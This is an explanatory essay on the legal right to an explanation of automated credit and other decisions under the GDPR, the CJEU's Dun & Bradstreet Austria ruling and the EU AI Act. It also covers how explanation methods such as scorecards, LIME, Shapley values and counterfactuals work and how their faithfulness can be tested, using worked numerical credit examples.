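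The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that *OQ v Land Hessen* left open how much an affected person can learn about the logic of a decision. The CJEU addressed that question in a case about a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month.

An Austrian operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company then called Bisnode, had carried out the assessment. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order, claiming that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose anything further.

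The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. That decision became final, but the company gave her no more information. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused, saying the company had already done enough.

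CK then sued in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to help determine what the company had to disclose. The expert's minimum list included the personal data used to calculate her score (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, and the value she had received for each factor. It also included the ranges within which different data earned the same value, so that CK could see, for example, where each age band began and ended. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

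There was good reason to want a check. The information CK had received, including her score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal was apparently that she could not be relied on to pay 10 euros a month.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people like CK "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. The judges first compared translations of the word "meaningful" in the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words closer to "useful", the Romanian one closer to "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish ones emphasise importance. They treated these meanings as complementary. They also considered the purpose of the information. Article 22 entitles a person to state her view of a decision and to contest it, and she cannot properly do either without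 understanding the reasons for it.

On this point, Selbst and Powles's reading prevailed. Wachter and her co-authors were still right that Recital 71 is not binding. The judges treated it as a guide to interpreting Article 15, which is binding.

The company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because the judges considered both too long or too hard to understand. The more complicated its system is, the more work a controller has to do to explain it, and it cannot use the complexity as an excuse.

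The CJEU decided that sending CK a complex formula would not be enough, but it did not forbid disclosing the formula. However, it also quoted official guidelines under which controllers do not necessarily have to reveal the full algorithm. The expert had concentrated on what CK would need to verify the score, while the CJEU was more concerned with what she would need to understand it.

For credit profiles, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise describes this as something that "could" be appropriate. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, had recommended soon after denying that the GDPR required one. Such an explanation can give a person grounds for a complaint even when she cannot make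 the change it describes. CK would probably not move house to get a telephone contract, but if she learned that the company would have approved her at a different address, she could argue that her address was a poor reason to refuse her.

The words "actually applied" are perhaps the most demanding in the judgment. A company is not allowed to give a plausible account of how it might have reached a score if it really reached it another way. The judges said the company in CK's case must therefore explain any difference between its real assessment of her and the result it had sent her. However, they did not adopt the expert's proposal for checking the company's account, and an applicant who receives a short, clear explanation usually cannot tell whether it is true.

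### Who weighs trade secrets

Companies often have a legitimate interest in keeping a scoring method secret, since competitors could copy it. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a member state cannot decide in advance the outcome of every conflict between access and secrecy.

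A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the applicant may see. It may allow full disclosure, partial disclosure or, for some items, none, but the controller cannot use secrecy to refuse all information. The same procedure applies if the explanation contains other people's personal data, such as the scores in the list that the Viennese expert wanted.

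This resembles the division Wiewiórowski proposed in 2023, in which the public receives an understandable account and the authorities can see the details. It also partly answers the objection by Busuioc and her co-authors that explanations leave a company in control of what it reveals. CK's explanation will still be the company's own account, but a judge can compare it with the underlying material, provided somebody brings the case and the judge understands that material. CK had complained successfully by 2019, but she was still trying to obtain her explanation in 2025.

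### What organisations disclose

Alexander Wulf and Ognyan Seizov studied earlier practice in an article whose title begins *"Please understand we cannot provide further information"* (2022). They surveyed people online about how they expected organisations to inform them of automated processing, then analysed the notices of 100 organisations. The notices fell clearly short of these expectations.

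The survey measured what people want, which is not a legal standard, and people who want more information may not be able to use it. An organisation's general notice may also differ from its answer to someone who asks about their own case. The notices date from before *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, when a company could still cite the unsettled law as a reason for saying little. Even so, the study makes it doubtful that organisations will supply good explanations merely because the GDPR requires meaningful information.

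### The AI Act's two kinds of explanation

The AI Act distinguishes between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, many of which fall under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) gives analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples of high-risk use.

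Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities, accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. These duties help the bank understand the product it has bought, but Article 13 gives the refused applicant no right to demand anything from the bank or its supplier.

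Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* requires deployers to give a person who asks "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played in a decision about them and of the main elements of that decision. The table compares this right with the one in the GDPR.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The controller, which may be a credit agency | The deployer, such as the bank |
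| Which decisions | Those based solely on automated processing, including a score on which someone else draws strongly | Those based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure |
| If a person makes the final decision | The right may not apply | The right still applies |
| Effect on the individual | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
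| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 closes much of the gap left after *OQ v Land Hessen*. A bank cannot avoid it by having a caseworker review each score. The "main elements of the decision" could also include the bank's pass mark, which a credit agency's explanation of the score would leave out. Article 86 supplements the GDPR, applying only where other EU law does not already provide the right. It also has exceptions where other laws restrict the duty to explain.

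The final Act also corrects one weakness that Busuioc and her co-authors found in the draft. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority.

### Which of these rules apply now

The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. Days earlier, the EU changed the timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The legislators explained in the preamble to the Omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late and that compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

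The Omnibus postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain most rules on high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery or medical devices. The postponed sections include Article 13, so providers of credit-scoring systems do not have to comply with it until December 2027.

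The right to explanation in Article 86 has probably applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, which was written before the Omnibus. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns against assuming a blanket postponement, because the Omnibus delays only particular obligations and the rest of the Act keeps its original dates. The postponement covers only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

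A bank could argue that it has nothing to explain until December 2027, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and the rules in Chapter III that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are postponed until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists, and that legislators who wanted to delay her right could have postponed Article 86 too. Her argument follows the text more closely, but only a court can settle the question.

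Even if she is right, she may have trouble using Article 86 before December 2027. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them is in Article 26, which is also in the postponed part of Chapter III. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records a grace period for it. An applicant may therefore have a right to an explanation without knowing there is an AI system to ask about. The bank may also owe her an explanation before its supplier has to provide the information needed to give one.

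None of this delays the GDPR, so CK's right to an explanation does not depend on the AI Act's timetable. The Omnibus expressly leaves the GDPR and Regulation 2018/1725 unaffected, apart from specific provisions such as one that lets organisations process sensitive data to detect bias.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR. Its draft replaces the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which controllers may make them, largely the existing exceptions. The draft also makes clear that a controller can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision, which would make it easier for banks to justify automated refusals. The regulation adopted in July 2026 amended the AI Act and the EU's rules on aviation and machinery, not the GDPR, so the European Parliament and the Council must approve the change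 to Article 22 separately.

### Why the EDPS calls explainability a "sine qua non"

The rights of applicants and citizens depend on organisations being able to explain their systems. The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), published on 11 November, is addressed to the EU institutions as controllers. It calls interpretability and explainability a "sine qua non", or indispensable condition, for these institutions to meet their obligations under Regulation 2018/1725.

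The EDPS uses "transparency" here more narrowly than many writers on AI, to mean the controller's duty to give meaningful information to affected people. Interpretability and explainability concern how well the controller understands the system. An institution must understand its system to give people meaningful information about it, but the EDPS adds that understanding alone does not satisfy the duty of transparency, since an institution could understand its system perfectly and tell nobody.

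The guidance gives a formula for house prices as an example of an interpretable model. It starts at 100,000 and adds 50 for each square metre, 10,000 for each room and 30,000 for each point of a postcode score. Anyone can work out that an 80-square-metre home with three rooms and a postcode score of 2 comes to 194,000, and that the postcode accounts for 60,000 of it. With a sentence explaining the postcode score, a formula this short might be plain enough for an affected person under the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* standard. A neural network that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays cannot be explained with a comparable formula.

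According to the guidance, an institution needs this understanding to judge whether a system performs as expected, find errors and biases, notice misuse, check that the system's criteria match the institution's aims, and allow audits. Each of these tasks is relevant to data protection law. Fair processing, for example, requires an institution to identify and correct biases that could lead to discrimination. The EDPS also observes that complex AI makes it harder for institutions to justify their decisions about individuals.

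Against the risk of an unexplainable system, the EDPS lists three measures:

- **Documentation.** It should cover the type of model and why the institution or its supplier chose it, the origin and suitability of the training data, accuracy for different groups, possible biases, and what the system cannot do.
- **Explanation techniques.** Institutions should consider feature-attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP.
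- **Statistical analysis.** Institutions should analyse the system's outputs and explain the rationale behind the results, or the lack of one.

These measures are weaker than "sine qua non" suggests. Documentation and statistics describe a system's general performance, so an opaque but thoroughly tested system could satisfy both. Only the explanation techniques address individual outputs, and institutions merely have to consider them. The guidance contains no instruction to prefer interpretable models, although institutions would have to document why they chose another kind.

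The EDPS describes its guidance as a framework for assessing risks, not a set of compliance guidelines, and issued it as a data protection authority, without prejudice to the AI Act. The strongest consequence comes from the general procedure for managing risk: an institution that cannot reduce a system's risks by reasonable means has to find another solution and consult the EDPS. The risk of an unexplainable system arises as early as when an institution is choosing what to buy, while it can still make adequate documentation a condition of the tender or select a simpler product. Once it has bought an opaque model, it has to rely mainly on methods that try to explain the model from the outside.

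## How explanations are produced

A bank can obtain reasons for its credit scores by using an interpretable model or by applying a post-hoc method to an opaque one.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model treats applicants in general, while a local explanation concerns one output. Methnani (2026), in the university lecture *Promises and Perils of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gives "Why was Sarah denied a loan?" as a local example. She also describes cohort explanations, which compare groups, such as people living north and south of a river.

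### One applicant and four scores

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants on whether they have a low income and whether they have recently missed payments. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 35. Its reference applicant has an ordinary income and no recent missed payments, and scores 50. Another applicant has a low income and has recently missed payments, and she scores 10.

| | No recent arrears | Recent arrears |
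|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income | 50, approved | 30, refused |
| Low income | 40, approved | 10, refused |

Low income alone subtracts 10 points and arrears alone subtract 20, but together they subtract 40. The extra 10 points come from an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the other. A global explanation of this model would be that arrears subtract 20 points for people with ordinary incomes and 30 for people with low incomes.

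A person can read four numbers without special software. The post-hoc methods become useful when the model has several hundred inputs and the bank can only submit applications and see the scores. An example with two inputs is enough to show how the methods work, and a reader can check the results by hand.

### Models that people can read

The bank could write this model as a scorecard. Every applicant starts with 50 points and loses 10 for low income, 20 for recent arrears and another 10 for having both. The scorecard is a global explanation, and an applicant can also use it to work out her own score and what would change it.

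Statisticians and doctors have written such scorecards by hand for decades. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which appeared in a journal the following year, describes how computers can find equally short models in data. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives the example of a rule list, a sequence of if-then rules. The algorithm looks for the list that minimises

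share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the minimum reduction in the error rate that justifies an additional rule. If it is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try one by one, so the algorithm CORELS uses theorems to discard large groups of them at once. On data from Broward County in Florida, it found the best list in under a minute. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. According to Rudin, these three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses more than 130 factors and whose secrecy has hampered outside researchers.

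The explainable boosting machine, developed by Microsoft Research, is more flexible. As *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes it, the model calculates a contribution for each input and adds the contributions up. The bank can plot the contribution of income, for instance, as a curve, which may rise steeply and then level off. Because the score is the sum of the contributions, listing them explains an individual result exactly.

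A purely additive model cannot impose an extra penalty for a combination of factors. If all four groups in the example are equally common, the best-fitting additive formula starts at 52.5 and subtracts 15 for low income and 25 for arrears. It gives the four groups scores of 52.5, 37.5, 27.5 and 12.5. Each score differs from the original model's by 2.5 points, but every decision is the same.

The basic difference between the two routes is the accuracy of the explanation. The formula describes exactly how the bank scores people if the bank uses it to make decisions. But if the bank keeps the original model and offers the formula as an explanation, every applicant receives a slightly false account of her score.

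Some interpretable models can include combinations of factors. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes penalised logistic tree regression, which uses small decision trees to find combinations such as low income with arrears, then gives each useful combination its own weight in a conventional regression formula.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means that it works with any model, because it needs only the model's outputs. LIME fits a simple model to the opaque one in the neighbourhood of a single case:

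1. **Vary the input.** The software creates altered versions of the application. Here there are only four: the original, one without the arrears, one with an ordinary income, and one with both changes.
2. **Query the model.** The bank's model gives these versions 10, 40, 30 and 50 points.
3. **Weight by closeness.** Versions that resemble the original count for more. Suppose the original has a weight of 1, a version with one change has a weight of 1/4, and the version with two changes has a weight of 1/16.
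4. **Fit a simple model.** The software finds the additive formula that comes closest to the weighted scores. In this case it starts at 56.4 and subtracts 18 for low income and 28 for arrears.

The last step minimises the sum of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² over all the versions z, where f is the bank's model, g is the simple model and π is the weight. A further term penalises complicated explanations. Ribeiro and his co-authors limit the number of inputs an explanation can include, so an applicant might see the six most important out of several hundred.

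The formula gives this applicant 10.4 points, close to her real score of 10, but it gives the reference applicant 56.4 instead of 50. This error is acceptable in LIME because the explanation only has to be accurate near the case it explains. Ribeiro and his co-authors call this local fidelity and warn that an input may matter a lot locally but little in general, or the reverse.

The result also depends on the weights. If all four versions count equally, the formula subtracts 15 for income and 25 for arrears. If distant versions count for almost nothing, the figures approach 20 and 30, even though the bank's model is the same. Whoever sets up LIME must choose the size of the neighbourhood, and the applicant will probably never hear about that choice.

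LIME has helped people find serious faults in models. Ribeiro and his co-authors applied it to a model that classified messages from online discussion groups as "Christianity" or "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The accuracy figure did not reveal that the model had learned a quirk of the message headers.

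LIME's inventors acknowledge that it has limits. If the model behaves irregularly even close to the case being explained, there may be no additive formula that describes it well. The parts of the input that LIME varies may also be unsuitable. For images, LIME greys out patches, so it cannot show that a model classified a photograph as "retro" because of its overall sepia tint.

### Shapley values and SHAP

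Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with bringing the idea to machine learning in 2010. There, the inputs take the place of the players, and the method divides the difference between two scores among them. In this case, the difference is the 40 points between the reference applicant's 50 and this applicant's 10.

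The difficulty is that the order matters. Start with the reference applicant and change her income first, and the score falls from 50 to 40, then to 10 when the arrears are added. Income accounts for 10 points and arrears for 30. Change the arrears first, and the score falls from 50 to 30 and then to 10, so each accounts for 20. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

- Income: (−10 − 20) / 2 = −15
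- Arrears: (−30 − 20) / 2 = −25

For a model with n inputs, the general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The term v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, which is always one half when there are two inputs. The second bracket is the change in the score when i is added to S.

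The formula requires four scores for two inputs but more than a trillion for forty, so nobody calculates it in full for a large model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP, a family of methods for approximating Shapley values. One of them, Kernel SHAP, works much like LIME in that it tries out combinations of inputs and fits an additive formula to the scores. But Lundberg and Lee derived its weights so that the fitted formula yields Shapley values. In the credit example, these weights make the formula match the scores of 50 and 10 exactly. It then divides the 10-point interaction equally, adding 5 points to each input's separate effect, which again gives 15 and 25.

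Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The shares add up exactly to the difference between the two scores. A missing input receives a share of zero. If a model changes so that an input has at least as large an effect in every combination with the other inputs, its share does not fall. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee all three properties, as the applicant's 10.4 points illustrate. The theorem is a good reason to prefer Shapley values for dividing a score among its inputs, but an applicant may want to know something else.

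The shares also depend on the starting point, which in SHAP is normally the model's average prediction rather than a single reference applicant. Most models cannot process an application with blanks, so the software fills them with values from other people's data. Simpler versions of SHAP treat inputs as independent, so they may test the model on unrealistic combinations, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

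If the bank instead compares this applicant with a low-income borrower who has no arrears and scores 40, arrears account for all 30 points of the difference and income for none. The numbers in both comparisons are correct, but the second makes it seem that her income did not matter. A bank that would rather not discuss how it treats poorer applicants could choose the second.

### Counterfactual explanations

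The methods described so far divide up a score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, start from what an affected person might want, which is to understand the decision, contest it or get a different result next time. They argue that none of this requires knowing the model's internal logic. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that the applicant would have received it with an income of £45,000.

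To find such a statement, the software searches for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y]² + d(x, x′)

Here y is the desired score, and d measures how far the altered application is from the original one, x. The first term penalises altered applications whose scores differ from y, and the second penalises large changes. The software increases λ until the score is close enough to y.

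For the applicant with 10 points, raising her income alone brings the score to 30, which is still too low. Clearing the arrears alone brings it to 40, and changing both brings it to 50. Clearing the arrears is therefore the smallest change that leads to approval. The bank can tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had had no recent arrears.

The search results depend heavily on how the software measures distance. Wachter and her co-authors trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test results. They then searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average predicted grade. With the simplest measure of distance, the search produced fractional and negative values for race. When they restricted race to the two values in the data, it produced impossible earlier grades, including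 one below zero. They obtained sensible results with a measure that accounts for how much each input normally varies and favours changing only a few inputs.

For some Black students, the explanation was that they would have had an average predicted grade if they had been white and had a certain test result. This was evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. The explanations for white students did not mention race, although they came from the same network. As Wachter and her co-authors point out, a counterfactual that leaves out a characteristic is no evidence that the characteristic was irrelevant.

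An applicant may also be unable to act on a counterfactual. If "recent" means within the past year, paying the debt today will not remove the missed payments from her record, and she can only wait. Methnani lists actionability, plausibility and closeness to the original case among the properties of a good counterfactual. Closeness and actionability can conflict, since the smallest change may be one that the person cannot make. Rudin objects that the smallest change can differ from person to person. One borrower could easily repay a thousand dollars while another would find it easier to earn more, and the software lacks this information. Wachter and her co-authors recommend offering several different counterfactuals, which helps with this problem but makes the explanation longer.

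### What the applicant learns

The table shows what the bank could write to the applicant with each method.

| Explanation | What the bank could write | What she would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | "Everyone starts at 50. We subtract 10 for low income, 20 for recent arrears and another 10 for both." | Why these deductions are justified |
| LIME | "For applications like yours, arrears lower the score by about 28 points and low income by about 18." | How the bank chose which applications count as similar |
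| Shapley values | "Compared with our reference applicant, you lost 25 points for arrears and 15 for income." | Whether solving either problem would be enough |
| Counterfactual | "Without the recent arrears, we would have approved your loan." | That her income also lowered her score |

None of the four letters justifies the pass mark of 35.

Shapley shares are unreliable as advice about what to change. The applicant might add 25 to her 10 points and expect to score 35 after clearing her arrears, but she would score 40. That mistake is harmless here, but a similar one could do harm at another bank. Suppose a second bank's model gives 30 points to people whose only problem is a low income and 20 to people whose only problem is arrears, with the other two scores still 50 and 10. The Shapley shares are again −15 and −25, but an applicant who cleared her arrears would score 30 and be refused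 again. The two banks could therefore send identical letters, even though clearing the arrears first would help only the first bank's applicant.

A counterfactual avoids that mistake but is less useful to a regulator. Wachter and her co-authors themselves think large-scale statistical analysis is probably the best way to find systematic bias. The bank could give the applicant both a counterfactual and an attribution, since two sentences are not much harder to read than one.

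In its checklist for organisations that use post-hoc tools, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises them to recognise that these tools do not give a full picture of an opaque model. They should also make this clear to the staff who use the system and the people who receive its decisions. The letters in the table contain no such warning.

### Does understandable AI have to be less accurate?

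Banks would have little reason to use LIME or SHAP if interpretable models were always as accurate as opaque ones. In the EDPS blog post, Cervera Navas said it is hard to make AI understandable "to everyone" without losing predictive accuracy. He gave no evidence for this, and many researchers have also taken it for granted.

Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Her claim mainly concerns structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income or number of missed payments). She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on such data once it has been properly prepared. She also criticises a well-known diagram by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. The diagram has no numbers on its axes and does not come from any experiment.

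One of Rudin's examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. The algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Because the models were interpretable, the researchers could read the results, notice errors in the data and correct them, and they gained much more this way. Another example is a 2018 competition held by FICO, a US credit-scoring company, which told entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that the two approaches performed equally well on FICO's data.

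She also offers a theoretical reason, the Rashomon set argument, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. When data is limited, many different models may predict almost equally well. The larger this set of good models is, the more likely it is to include one that people can read. The additive formula for the credit example, which gives the same four decisions as the original model, is a small illustration. But the argument does not guarantee that a readable model exists for a given problem, or that anyone will find it with reasonable effort.

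The evidence from lending is mixed. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, consistently gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC measures how often a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so the ensembles ranked three to five more pairs in every hundred correctly, which matters to a large lender. Even so, logistic regression, the formula behind most traditional scorecards, remains the standard in regulated consumer lending.

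More recent results depend heavily on which interpretable model the researchers chose. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives each category equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, a popular opaque method, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, but a decision tree scored 0.932 and the paper's own neural network, designed to be interpretable, scored 0.955. Testing only logistic regression would therefore have exaggerated how much performance is lost by using an interpretable model. The network's designers have an interest in its success, however, and a refused applicant might find it less readable than they do.

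*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares an explainable boosting machine with nine other models and finds practically no difference in their scores. In one of its main comparisons, the explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, while the opaque models CatBoost and TabICL scored 0.8439 and 0.8440. These differences are well within the 0.005 margin that the researchers had set in advance. The explainable boosting machine also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes on specialised hardware.

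TabICL is a tabular foundation model. Developers train such models in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables, and a bank can then apply one to its own data without training it again. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, and the newest of these models had the best average results. Their advantage was greatest where there were few data or few defaults. Because these models are opaque, the result gives some support to Cervera Navas. But an average lead across 14 datasets does not show how much accuracy a particular bank would lose by using a scorecard, and the paper also cites several studies in which new interpretable methods lost little or no accuracy.

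A bank cannot easily predict which interpretable model will suit its data. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For tasks that sort cases into two categories, such as "will repay" and "will default", they found no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which method would perform best. Models designed to be very compact also took much longer to train. An organisation that tries one interpretable model, gets a poor result and buys a black box may have given up too early, but trying several takes time and expertise that a small agency may not have.

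A scorecard cannot use the colour of a single pixel or the presence of a single word the way it uses income, because the meaning depends on everything around it. Baesens and his co-authors describe deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, as the uncontested leader for both images and language. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with typical examples it has learned. It may identify a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training data. These comparisons are part of the network's calculation, and she reports roughly the same accuracy as for the original black boxes. But knowing that the network matched two patches does not explain which similarities produced the match, and her examples do not extend to systems that interpret or write free text.

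Cervera Navas's claim is therefore too broad for the kind of decision he had in mind. Recruiters and lenders often work with tabular data, where a good interpretable model may sacrifice little or no accuracy. His words "to everyone" make the claim more defensible, because a model that specialists consider interpretable can still be too complex for an applicant to understand. Ribeiro and his co-authors note that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction when hundreds of inputs contribute to it, even if every weight is visible. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, but also that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

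Whether an interpretable model can match a black box's accuracy varies from case to case, so Rudin suggests making organisations check. Her stricter proposal would prohibit black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. The milder rule would fit well with the EDPS's 2025 guidance, which already expects EU institutions to document why they or their suppliers chose a type of model. An institution could then see how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using an interpretable model before paying for an opaque system.

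### Explaining language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make explanations easy to get. If a caseworker uses one to assess a loan file and it recommends refusal, she can ask why. The answer will be in plain language, and she can ask for a shorter or more technical version. In this respect, the answer is closer to what the EDPS wants than a chart of Shapley values is.

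But the model generates its explanation in the same way as any other text, by producing words that plausibly follow what came before. This process does not ensure that the explanation describes how the model reached its recommendation, so researchers have to test that separately. The caseworker can do a simple counterfactual test herself. If the explanation cites the arrears, she can delete them from the file, ask for a new recommendation and see whether it changes. This test does not rely on the model's description of itself.

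Developers can also apply LIME or Shapley values to text, for instance by removing words and seeing how the output changes. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* cautions that with models this complex, the result only approximates the actual reasoning and may not be accurate or consistent.

Other researchers study a neural network's internal representations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes an input. They try to find out what information these contain, for example by checking whether a simple formula can recover a particular fact from them. Methnani describes researchers who measured how much concepts familiar to doctors contributed to a network's grading of diabetic eye disease from medical images. A doctor who saw the results wanted the model to give less weight to one of these concepts when grading an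 early stage of the disease. Greying out patches of the image, as LIME does, would not have identified that concept.

*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that researchers have often found readable information in language models about the task, concepts and intermediate steps of a calculation. This information falls far short of a complete account of why a model gave a particular answer. A network may contain information that it does not use, so finding "arrears" in its representations would not prove that arrears led to the refusal. To establish that, researchers have to alter the representation and see whether the output changes.

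The paper applies these techniques to TabPFN, a family of tabular foundation models that includes one of the top performers in the credit comparison by Baesens and colleagues. TabPFN uses the same basic architecture as language models, and according to the paper, very little is currently understood about how it reaches its predictions. A bank that replaces its scorecard with such a model would give up a model that people can read for one that raises the same problem of explanation as language models.

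## Whether an explanation is true to the system

Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that scores people automatically has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied". A post-hoc method can supply an explanation, but someone then has to check whether it is faithful to the model. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2025) counts an explanation as correct if it accurately represents the considerations a model used and the weight it gave them.

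Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation sounds right to its reader. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant because of her postcode. A letter attributing the refusal to her missed payments would be plausible, because banks do care about missed payments, but unfaithful. A letter that truthfully cites the postcode may seem so odd that she suspects a clerical error. The LIME explanation showing that a model sorted messages by the word "Posting" also sounded wrong, but it was useful because it was true. Readers' opinions of an explanation therefore cannot establish its faithfulness.

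Robbins doubts that people can check whether a post-hoc explanation is true to the model. He compares it to a translation from German given to someone who knows no German. People use machine learning to find patterns they cannot put into words, he argues, so they have no original to compare the explanation with. The analogy is a useful warning, but it overstates the difficulty. A traveller who knows no German can still test translated directions by following them. Similarly, if an explanation attributes a low credit score to arrears, the bank can remove the arrears from the application and run it again to see whether the score rises. This tests only the model's behaviour, and what happens inside the model may remain unknown.

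### How to test an explanation

One test of an explanation is to remove the inputs it identifies as important and see whether the output changes. The applicant with a low income and recent arrears scored 10 points. She would score 40 with a clean payment record and 30 with an ordinary income, so an explanation that ranks arrears above income passes the test.

Removing one input at a time can miss causes that duplicate each other. Suppose a bank gives 10 points to anyone with a low income, arrears or both, and 50 to everyone else. Removing either problem would leave an applicant who has both at 10, so neither would seem to matter.

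Removing inputs can also produce an application unlike any in the training data, and the score may change merely because the case is unusual. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) describe "remove and retrain", in which researchers train the model again with and without the supposedly important inputs. They point out that people who use post-hoc explanations often have no access to the underlying model. Retraining also creates a new model, which may not behave like the one that scored the applicant.

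Another test is to try the explanation method on a model whose scores have a known cause. A bank could build a test model that scores people only on arrears and check whether the method identifies arrears as the cause. Success would be encouraging, but only indirect evidence that the method works on the bank's real model, because that model is more complicated and nobody has a list of its true causes.

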